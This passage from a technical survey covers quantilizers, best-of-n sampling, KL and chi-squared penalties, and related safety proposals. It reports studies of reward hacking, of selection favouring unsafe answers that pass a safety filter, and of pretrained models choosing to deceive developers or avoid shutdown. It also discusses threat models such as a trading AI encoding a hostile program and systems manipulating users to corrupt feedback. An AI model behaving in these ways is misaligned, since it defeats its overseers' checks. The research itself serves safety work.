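Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the theorem, are much less worried about imitators without an optimizer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that no person has ever gained control over all of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very badly. They also discuss a case close to Jermyn's, in which an imitator comes to treat its own text as a story about an AI that takes over the world. They reply that a human author could write such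 a story but would not know how to make the plot work in reality, and neither would a faithful imitation of that author.

Cohen and Hutter also respond to David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), which argues that a model that copies human decisions well will probably learn a planning process of its own. As they restate the worry, the model may learn to "achieve this goal in the best way" because that may be simpler to describe than "achieve this goal as a person would". They answer that people's actions plainly differ from ruthless optimal planning, and that a capable imitator would notice the difference.

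These arguments are persuasive for an imitator used without a quantilizer, or for a quantilizer with a q of perhaps 0.5. They are weaker when q is small, because quantilizing can make a very unlikely failure up to 1/q times as likely. Cohen and Hutter also address only extinction, and smaller harms don't require a superhuman plan. For example, human authors know enough about fraud to write a fictional swindler whose scheme would work.

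### What pretrained models do

The closest thing developers have to a general imitator of people is a pretrained language model that has not yet been trained to be an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on different text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, an aligned one that followed the developers' wishes and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

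| Text used in pretraining | Questions on the same situations as the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The 45 per cent figure suggests that these models only weakly predicted that an AI would behave well. It does not mean that nearly half of a pretrained model's behaviour is harmful, since guessing would give 50 per cent and Tice and colleagues wrote the misaligned options to be tempting. When a prompt describes an AI, the model predicts what an AI would do, and the good behaviour of real people is little evidence about that. Synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of the training text changed the answers a great deal.

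Even the best of the four models would make a risky base distribution. If U favoured the misaligned option, a 0.1-quantilizer could raise its frequency from 9 per cent to 90 per cent.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested whether pretrained models would complete harmful requests. The ordinary model did so in 9.89 per cent of cases. Models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety did so in 2.92 or 1.01 per cent, depending on the version. A 0.1-quantilizer could therefore complete harmful requests in up to about 99 per cent of cases with the ordinary model as its base, and up to about 10 per cent with the safest one. Such pretraining can make γ roughly ten times safer on a known kind of harm, but the remaining rate is still far above the one in 100 million that a demanding task might require.

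Developers could use a model that has had further safety training as γ. Such a model may be safer than an ordinary imitator, but it is a less faithful model of people. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that pretrained models have little or no preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. The preference appears with further training, and it then also affects what the model predicts the user will write. Evidence that people behave safely would therefore no longer show that γ does, and designers would have to test the model itself.

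### Text that people did not write

A model trained on recent web pages also learns from text that other models wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

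Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, give a much lower figure for July 2026, finding significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted only the pages that a single detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes and included other languages. The corrected estimates aren't exact either. For 2019, when very little AI-written text can have existed, they put the share at between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent for different parts of the web. By either estimate, AI-written text is now common enough to fill a quantilizer's entire top tenth if it scores well.

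People's safety record doesn't cover AI-written text, though such text is not necessarily worse than human writing and much of it comes from models with safety training. AI-written text in the training data also weakens the argument that an imitator can't produce a plan beyond human ability, because that argument assumes that humans wrote the data.

Designers can reduce the problem by choosing sources with less AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that such text appears on 11.6 per cent of pages from the best-connected sites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected. It is also rarer on government and university sites, and pages from before 2022 contain almost none. But an imitator trained only on those older pages would have no information about later events, so it would encounter more unfamiliar situations in use, where imitators are least reliable.

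## Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties in language models

Developers of language models already use best-of-n sampling, which closely resembles quantilizing. A base model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes the method as widely used, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports that developers also use it in training leading models. Here γ is the base model's distribution over answers and U is the reward model's score, so experiments with best-of-n are the nearest thing to a practical test of quantilizers.

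### The same cap on every output

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under γ, because it chooses among only n draws. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, so the expected hidden cost of best-of-n is also at most n · k.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact probabilities. When no two answers share a score and each answer is very unlikely, an answer that outscores a fraction u of γ's answers has a ratio of about

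n · u^(n−1)

Best-of-10 sampling makes the very best answers about 10 times as likely as they are under the base distribution, answers at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and answers at the median 0.02 times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth 10 times as likely and never returns the rest, so best-of-n is like a quantilizer with a blurred threshold. All ten draws miss the top tenth 35 per cent of the time, and best-of-10 then returns an answer that the quantilizer would never return.

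The quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule under the same cap, so best-of-n gains less. The table gives the gains in standard deviations for normally distributed scores, and the KL divergences from γ in nats.

| n, or 1/q | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, quantilizer | Divergence, best-of-n | Divergence, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
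| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

The quantilizer's divergence is ln n. The figures for best-of-n come from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treated as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws rarely repeat an answer, as with most long texts.

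Best-of-n scores higher than a quantilizer with the same KL divergence. At 1.40 nats, best-of-10 gains 1.54 standard deviations, while a quantilizer, with a q of about 0.25, gains only 1.28. This gives researchers who judge methods by score per nat a reason to prefer best-of-n. Designers who fear rare disasters should care more about the cap, and the quantilizer scores higher for a given cap.

In practice, best-of-n sampling and quantilization are nearly interchangeable. Over the hundred equally likely plans, best-of-10 has an average score of 91.4 and picks plan 100 with a probability of 9.6 per cent. If that plan does a hidden harm of 1,000, the expected true value is −4.2, compared with −4.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer. A developer could approximate the quantilizer more closely by drawing 100 answers and picking at random from the ten best. Each answer would still be at most 10 times as likely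 as under the base distribution, and the average answer would rank at about the 95th percentile instead of the 91st, but each reply would take ten times as many draws.

### Training a model on its own best answers

Best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for every reply by n. Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead train a model to produce in one draw the answer that best-of-n would have picked. Taking the best of n answers, each already the best of n, gives the best of n². So they train the model towards the best of two answers from a reference copy, replace the copy with the improved model, and repeat.

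Ten perfect rounds would turn the model into a best-of-1,024 sampler, with a limit on cost of 1,024k. The limit compounds as it does in repeated quantilizing, and nothing in the method fixes the final n. The trained model also only approximates its target, so the sampling procedure's limit doesn't automatically apply to it. Sessa and colleagues minimize a mixture of the KL divergences in both directions, and both are averages, so the model could still make a rare answer far more than n times as likely.

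Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is the exact solution to a training problem with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile under γ and the penalty has weight 1/(n − 1). Like a quantilizer, best-of-n therefore uses only U's ranking of the answers. Ordinary training with a KL penalty uses the scores themselves, which matters for what the penalty can guarantee.

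### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so developers commonly have it maximize

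expected U − λ · KL(P‖γ)

Here P is the model being trained, λ is the weight of the penalty, and γ is usually an earlier version of the model that developers trained on good demonstrations. The best possible P(a) is γ(a) times e^(U(a)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The penalty does limit how far the best P diverges from γ. The best P does at least as well on this objective as γ, which has no penalty, so its divergence is at most its gain in expected score divided by λ. If all scores lie within a range R, the divergence is at most R/λ and no ratio exceeds e^(R/λ). With scores between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 nats and the ratio at most about 22,000, so the expected hidden cost could be up to 22,000k. If scores have no upper limit, the ratio has none either, and the heavy-tailed failures that Kwa and colleagues studied can arise.

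The scale of the scores matters as much as λ. For the hundred plans, a λ of 10 gives results much like best-of-10, with an average score of 90.5 and a 9.5 per cent chance of choosing plan 100. If a new reward model ranked the plans identically but gave scores ten times as large, the chance of choosing plan 100 would rise to 63 per cent, while best-of-n and quantilizers would behave as before.

Many developers optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits each update by clipping the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the previous model's. This resembles a quantilizer's cap, but it compares the new model with the previous model instead of with γ. Even if no update raised an answer's probability by more than 20 per cent, a hundred updates could make the answer about 83 million times as likely.

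Published accounts treat the penalty as normal practice. Sessa and colleagues called it part of the standard strategy in 2024. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, wrote that almost all current alignment methods are designed to maximize a reward while keeping the model close to the original, and Liu and colleagues still present the penalized objective as common in 2026. These accounts describe the method in general, so a leading developer could set λ close to zero, or leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers, without contradicting any of them. Anyone relying on the penalty for safety would need the developer's own figures for λ and for the divergence after training.

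### True quality rises and then falls

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of excessive selection. They found that increasing n first improves the true quality of the selected answer and then lowers it, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in a paper on best-of-n selection for robots. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The more answers a system draws, the more likely it is that U overestimates the quality of the top-scoring one.

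Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the average true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this always held, developers could find the best n by increasing it until quality began to drop.

The theorem is too strong as stated because it allows any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score, plus those in the top 1 per cent. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 11 per cent at n = 1, 13 per cent at n = 2, 9 per cent at n = 7 and 63 per cent at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. Under best-of-n, expected true quality changes direction at most once as n grows if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Developers who know only the proxy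 scores can't check this condition.

Their experiments show the pattern. In one, a small language model, Pythia 1.4B, generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the researchers deliberately made the proxy wrong for the highest-scoring answers. True quality rose and then fell as n grew. When the proxy was wrong for only the top 5 per cent of answers, a well-tuned softer rule beat best-of-n by about 10 per cent from around n = 50.

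In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of the small reward models produced the same rise and fall. When a small model's scores disagreed with the larger one's throughout, the best policy was to ignore the small model's scores and sample from the base model.

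How much best-of-n helps at a large n depends heavily on the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports tests of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems with n = 8,192. Relative to the base model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6 per cent with the smallest of four reward models and raised it by 13.1 per cent with the largest.

The paper's theory explains why there is no safe choice of n for all cases. Let e be the root-mean-square error of U under γ, and let C measure coverage, as the average probability ratio that a good policy would need. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most that best-of-n can fall short of the good policy is

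C/n + e · √n

Increasing n shrinks the first term, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, but it raises the second, because more draws also include more overrated answers. The best n is proportional to (C/e)^(2/3), and with that choice the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to e^(2/3). Making the error 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this bound on the shortfall 100 times smaller, whereas the bound for the best possible method would become 1,000 times smaller.

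Best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee when answers are either right or wrong. If γ is right one time in a hundred, a policy that draws at random from γ's right answers has a ratio of exactly 100 for each of them. This policy is a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks answers by whether they are right. A well-chosen n, somewhat above 100, then loses little. But the developers must choose n without knowing C or e, which can both vary between prompts.

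### Softer selection

One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature controls how strongly the scores count, so the rule can range from a plain draw from γ to ordinary best-of-n. Because it always returns one of the n draws, it also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under γ.

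Khalaf and colleagues also propose choosing n at random, by adding one to a Poisson random number, and returning the best of those n draws. This caps the ratio at the average number of draws. When scores are spread evenly, the rule needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the best KL-penalized policy to reach the same average score. Their method for finding the best setting for either rule needs a sample of answers with true quality scores, which people or a more expensive model would have to supply.

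Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection on a simulated robot. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A simulator predicted where each would lead and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the best one before choosing again. The researchers added three kinds of error to the predictions, but not to the simulated world in which the robot acted. For each kind of error, they ran 60 task cases ten times.

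Selection still helped on average. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent and cut safety violations from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an accurate simulator, safe completion would have been 49.8 per cent and violations 4.5 per cent. More candidates made results worse in some tasks, which the researchers singled out because the effect was strong. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75.

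Softer selection improved these results modestly. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent for one kind of simulator error, from 47.8 to 52.2 for another and from 44.5 to 45.8 for the third. The researchers tried four temperatures, and these figures use the best one for each error, which was different in all three cases. Each percentage is based on 600 runs, so a difference of four points could be partly luck.

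With the first two kinds of error, soft selection completed slightly more tasks safely than ordinary selection did with the accurate simulator, but it also had more safety violations. If the gain in safe completion isn't luck, it may be because the simulator covers only the next five control steps, so even an accurate score is a proxy for finishing the whole task.

A cap on each choice can also become very loose over a long task. The robot chose again every five steps for up to 200 steps, or up to 40 choices. With a cap of 75 on each choice, the cap for the full sequence is 75^40, or about 10^75.

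### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the answer's score, a penalty they call "caution".

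They tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with n from 1 to 512. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table lists the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
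| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all. The penalty may work partly by favoring answers with a familiar layout. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it also ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Selecting for familiar layout would help on any test that requires a fixed format, but it might not catch a harmful answer written in the usual way.

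This method changes U but not the cap. At n = 512, all three columns have the same limit on expected hidden cost, 512k, although accuracy on the hardest test ranges from 1.7 to 22.1 per cent. The limit describes the worst case for any score, and a system's performance in practice depends mainly on the quality of its score.

### Common mistakes and rare disasters

Tests like these show that choosing the best of a few hundred draws can be enough to find a reward model's errors, which is a good reason to avoid a very small q in a quantilizer. But the tests measure common mistakes, and the k/q bound is useful mainly against rare ones.

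On GSM8K, the best accuracy with the reward model alone was 79.3 per cent, so the base model must have been wrong at least 20.7 per cent of the time. Five times that error rate is more than 100 per cent, so the bound allows any error rate when n is 5 or more. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against the bound.

If γ produces a catastrophe once in 100 million answers, best-of-512 would produce it at most about once in 195,000 answers, whatever the reward model. A test with a thousand questions would almost certainly miss it. How well a model's accuracy holds up as n grows therefore doesn't show whether it could produce such a catastrophe.

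### Chi-squared penalties

A third approach replaces the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to large ratios. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) · (P(a)/γ(a)) − 1

A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action it keeps 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so its χ² divergence from that distribution is 9. For best-of-10, the divergence is at most about 4.3, by a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024).

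A limit on χ² restricts how likely a rare event can become. If the event has probability ε under γ, its probability under P is at most

ε + √(χ² · ε · (1 − ε))

The table shows the highest probability the event can have under each of three limits, all just loose enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer.

| Probability under γ | Ratio at most 10 | χ² at most 9 | KL at most 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
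| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^11 | 3 in a million | 9.5% |

Between the last two rows, the event becomes a million times less likely under γ. Its highest possible probability falls by a factor of a million under the ratio cap, by a factor of a thousand under the χ² limit, and only by about half under the KL limit.

Developers can also subtract a multiple of χ² from the expected score during training or selection. With a penalty of (λ/2) · χ², which is close to λ times the KL divergence for small changes, the best policy gives zero probability to every action that scores below some threshold t. It gives each action above t a ratio of (U(a) − t)/λ. If scores lie within a range R, no ratio exceeds 1 + R/λ. For scores between 0 and 1 and a λ of 0.1, the cap is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty. A χ² penalty on bounded scores therefore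 limits expected hidden cost to a small multiple of k, which a KL penalty of a useful size can't do.

The cap still depends on the range of the scores, as the example of the hundred plans shows. The settings in the table below give all four rules about the same chance of picking plan 100. The last column shows how this chance changes if that plan's score under U is mistakenly 1,000 instead of 100.

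| Rule | Average score | Chance of plan 100 | Chance if plan 100 scores 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.5 | 10% | 10% |
| χ² penalty, λ = 1.9 | 94.0 | 10% | 100% |
| Best-of-10 | 91.4 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 90.5 | 9.5% | almost 100% |

Clipping the scores to a fixed range would restore the limit for both penalties.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a way to sample from the χ²-penalized policy without any training. The system draws answers from γ, uses their scores to estimate t, then accepts each further draw with probability proportional to its ratio. The method achieves the best possible dependence on the error e. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws n grows, because λ controls how hard it selects and n affects only how accurately it samples. According to the paper, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved the same guarantee for training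 in 2024, and showed that a KL penalty can fail to achieve it however λ is set. Khalaf and colleagues also list a 2025 paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan among the proposals to use χ² in training.

In tests with Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics, the χ² method with its best λ turned the weakest reward model's 5.6 per cent loss into a 0.9 per cent gain. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4 per cent, slightly less than the 13.1 per cent for best-of-n, a difference within the margin of error. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it discourages every unusual answer, including the good ones.

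*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) applies a similar rule to a system with a safety filter. The system draws n answers, discards those the filter judges unsafe, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. The filter sometimes passes unsafe answers, and selection can then favour them. In an artificial example, unsafe answers made up 2.3 per cent of those returned at n = 1 and 99.96 per cent at n = 8,192, because their scores varied more than those of safe answers.

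The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts that asked for harmful content, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to judge which of the chosen answers were unsafe. From n = 1 to n = 256, the unsafe share rose from 9.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent with one reward model but fell to 6.8 per cent with another. With the second reward model, the χ² rule chose unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, more often than best-of-n, because staying close to γ also limits how much selecting by a good score can improve on γ.

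For these prompts, γ is the model's output after filtering, and about one answer in eleven (9 per cent) is unsafe even without selection by score. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise that share to about 91 per cent in the worst case. Developers who don't trust the reward model to rank safe answers higher can get below 9 per cent only by making γ safer, through a better filter or a better underlying model.

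## Proposals that ask less of the base distribution

Making γ safer is hard, so several researchers have looked for rules that require less of it. Their proposals narrow the harms that γ has to be safe against, change where γ comes from, or do without it. In exchange, designers have to trust something else, such as a measure of harm or a model of the user.

### Harms that a program could recognize

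The k/q bound covers every non-negative cost function whose average under γ is at most k. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post objected that no practical algorithm seems to achieve this in general. Drawing 1/q samples is too slow when q is tiny, and developers can't train a model against a worst-case cost function they can't compute. The commenter suggested guarding only against cost functions that a program can learn and compute efficiently. Developers could then train two models side by side, one to choose actions and one to find a cost function under which those actions have a high cost.

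A reply suggested a version that needs no explicit cost function. One system acts, and an adversary bets at fixed odds that the action came from the system and not from γ. Suppose each source is equally likely, and a bet wins 1 if the action came from the system and loses 1/q if it came from γ. An adversary that bets on every action in some set D has average winnings proportional to

P(D) − γ(D)/q

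where P(D) and γ(D) are the probabilities that the system and γ produce an action in D. If the system respects the ratio cap, this is never positive. If the system makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, a perfect adversary profits by betting on that action alone. Training the system until no bet is profitable therefore enforces the cap, and developers need only samples from γ, not its probabilities.

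A real adversary enforces the cap only for sets of actions that it can recognize. So the average cost under γ has to be low only for recognizable harms, which would ease Taylor's worry about the butterfly effect. No efficient program can work out how somebody leaving for work late changes who is eventually born, so such effects no longer count towards k.

The designers must now assume that every harm that matters is recognizable. Taylor's trading AI, whose orders spell out a hostile program, shows how that assumption could fail. If the program were encrypted, the orders would look like coin tosses to an adversary without the key, but a computer with the key could still run the program. An adversary that sees a million of the system's actions will also probably miss one that comes up once in a billion, even if γ produces it only once in 10^15.

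### Doing no worse than the user

Kosoy, who extended quantilizing to Markov decision processes, has also proposed a system that maximizes expected utility under the "Hippocratic" constraint that it do no worse than its user would alone. The system learns how well things are going from the user's reports, so the main danger is an action that corrupts those reports, for instance by manipulating the user.

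The proof that a system can meet the constraint uses quantilizing. The base distribution is the user's own policy, and the score is the chance of eventual success that the user reports after a series of actions. If the user's own behaviour would corrupt the report with probability ε, a q-quantilizer corrupts it with probability at most ε/q. A reader asked whether q should be more than about twice ε, and Kosoy replied that it should probably be much more. At q = 2ε, the bound still allows corruption half the time.

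Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and q is 0.01, so the quantilizer corrupts at most 1 per cent of reports. If corruption can only make a report too favourable, the quantilizer's true chance of success is at most one percentage point below the user's. It may also be much higher than the user's, because the quantilizer favours whatever the user rates highly.

This relaxes the demand that γ be safe in absolute terms, because the standard is what would have happened without the system. The finished system also doesn't have to draw its actions from γ. Kosoy accepts, for the sake of safety, that a quantilizer over the user's policy can only do what the user might do. But a system that maximizes under the constraint might find better strategies, for example by assuming that the user is roughly rational. These gains depend on the beliefs that designers build into the system. If those beliefs are wrong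 about the user, the system may break the constraint without detecting it, and it has no ratio cap to limit the damage.

In another of Kosoy's designs, the system quantilizes over the questions it asks its user. It begins by doing nothing or imitating people, and departs from this only as it learns what is safe. The base distribution γ must make useful questions far more common than manipulative ones. If one question in 100 is useful and one in a billion is manipulative, a 0.01-quantilizer asks a manipulative one at most once in 10 million questions. Such a gap is easier to believe in for questions than for actions in general, although a very capable system might find manipulative questions that look ordinary. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator also asks its user for help, but it does so when its hypotheses about the user conflict.

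### Setting q from the quality of the score

Designers need a value for k to choose q. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes deriving k from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. The distribution γ can then be any distribution of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate, even one without a long record of safety, though Gillen's first choice is still a model that imitates people.

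The simplest way to get such a bound is to hold back some evaluated plans during training and test the score on them. Suppose all scores and true values lie between 0 and 1, and the average overestimate on 1,000 test plans is 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives 95 per cent confidence that k is at most 0.049. If the scores are evenly spread, the best q is √(2k), or about 0.31. With 100,000 test plans and the same average, the limit on k falls to 0.014 and the best q to 0.17. Some formulas give a bound without a separate test set, but that bound can be loose. In an example Gillen cites, one such formula bounds the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits at about 16 per cent, while the estimated true rate is 1.8 per cent.

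This calculation requires a limit on how bad a single plan can be. Gillen's method can therefore set q sensibly for ordinary errors in the score, but ruling out very rare catastrophes remains difficult.

It does give a reason to drop the very highest scores, as Altair had suggested. Gillen's score is a range of plausible values for each policy, and the range is wider where the score is less reliable. As a simplified example, suppose the designers estimate a typical error of 1 point for each of plans 1 to 99 and 100 points for plan 100. Suppose also that tests show the squared error, divided by the squared typical error, averages at most 1 under γ. The table compares two rules that draw evenly from ten plans.

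| Plans | Average score | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 to 100 | 95.5 | 100 | −4.5 |
| 90 to 99 | 94.5 | 3.2 | 91.3 |

Dropping plan 100 lowers the score by one point and removes nearly all the risk. In simulated examples with 40 policies, Gillen found that q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as information about the score improved, and that the best rule sometimes excluded the highest-scoring policies. A reader of the post argued that the best rule always keeps part of γ and multiplies it by a constant, for much the same reason that quantilizers are optimal. Gillen agreed that the result resembles a quantilizer that ranks actions by a cautious estimate of their value.

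Designers who knew the exact distribution of errors could do without randomness entirely. In the earlier example, where a scoring fault adds 1,000 points to one plan in 10,000, they could ignore every score above 500 and take the best of the remaining plans. Gillen warns that such a rule can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. This one would fail if a second fault added 10 points instead of 1,000.

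Another reader pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some assumption about errors. Designers therefore have to ask which assumption fits their problem. Gillen replied that a generalization bound has a clear meaning and that developers can measure it without guessing. However, the bound doesn't cover situations that γ never produces. Developers may also be tempted to select a little harder than their calculation allows, though Gillen hopes that a calculated q will be harder to tamper with than one chosen by hand.

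Benjamin Kolb's project plan *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes how existing training methods might produce such a system. Developers would flatten the score above a threshold β by replacing U with log σ((U − β)/α), then train with a KL penalty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how gradual the rise is. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) · σ((U(a) − β)/α). As α shrinks toward 0, this policy approaches a quantilizer. For any α, the ratio of an action's probability under this policy to its probability under γ is at most 1 divided by the average of σ under γ. Ordinary KL-penalized training has no such cap. Kolb notes that chance events in the environment complicate the method, because the system can't control them. The plan reports no experimental results.

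### Weighting actions by their impact

Gillen also worries that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and would discourage this by penalizing policies that gain too much power. A comment under issue 48 of the Alignment Newsletter proposed using a similar penalty to define the base distribution γ itself. Each action's probability would depend on its impact, measured by how much it changes the system's ability to achieve various other goals. Designers would then need an impact measure that gives harmful actions high values, instead of records of human behaviour or a model that predicts it.

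The penalty must also be steep enough to outweigh the number of harmful actions. Suppose there are 1,000 plans with an impact of 1 and a million with an impact of 10. If each plan's weight is e^(−impact), the high-impact plans account for 11 per cent of γ's probability, enough to fill a 0.1-quantilizer's entire selection. If the weight is e^(−2 × impact), they account for about one part in 66,000, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks one at most once in 6,600 choices.

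Someone asked what advantage this has over subtracting an impact penalty from U and maximizing the result. The proposer answered that the system would also be mild in its internal workings, which might prevent it from creating harmful optimizers inside itself. The proposer had not thought much further about the system's behaviour.

A clearer advantage is that a quantilizer can tolerate mistakes in the impact measure. If the measure wrongly gives one catastrophic plan an impact of 1, that plan has about a thousandth of γ's probability, so a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most about 1 per cent of the time. A maximizer takes it every time if the plan's score is high enough. The disadvantage is that useful plans may be much rarer under this γ than under one that describes human behaviour, because most low-impact actions achieve nothing, whereas people's actions usually have a purpose.

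### Quantilizing over values

Abram Demski's recursive quantilizers, which he first proposed in 2018, would let a system improve both γ and U. In the revised version, Demski (2020), in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, applies the rule to whole question-answering systems:

1. People supply a first base distribution over such systems and a first score for judging them.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution over systems.
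3. Two systems drawn independently from it each answer a question. One proposes a safe base distribution, and the other proposes a way of scoring systems.
4. A quantilizer uses their answers to produce the next distribution, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing.

Because the draws are independent, no system judges itself. In practice, developers would train a faster model to approximate the distribution after each round. The first score would be based on a literal reading of people's feedback, while later scores could be based on inferences about what people meant. People would therefore only have to supply a γ and a U good enough to start a process of improvement, not ones good enough for the final task.

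Demski himself raises serious objections. Each round can multiply the probability of catastrophe, c, by up to 1/q. If c is one in a million and q is 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds in which each output carries its full risk into the next base distribution. Random choices are also more dangerous here than in ordinary tasks, because one badly chosen score can distort every later round.

The first base distribution may also fail to give a useful bound. Many value systems may be as consistent as the intended one and as able to preserve themselves through later rounds. Suppose systems with the intended values turn up once in a billion draws, and systems with other self-preserving values turn up ten times as often. Finding the intended ones takes a q of about one in a billion, so c is ten times q and the bound allows a catastrophe with probability 1. The first score might still reject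 the others because they fit people's feedback less well, but designers would then be relying on the score again. Demski concluded that much of the safety would have to come from the safe distribution, and that quantilizers might be the wrong starting point.

A comment under the post suggests drawing only small modifications of the current system. Good systems would not have to be common in the base distribution, as long as catastrophic changes were rare among small ones. "Small" is hard to define, because a modified system could answer almost every question as before and differ only in the score it proposes for the next round.

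The same comment suggests stopping unless each round improves on the last, perhaps by halving the chance of catastrophe. If c started at one in a million and halved each time, a series of 0.1-quantilizers would have a total risk of at most one in 50,000, however many rounds there were. But each round's estimate of the risk would come from earlier systems, so one bad estimate could undo the guarantee.

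### Aiming at a target

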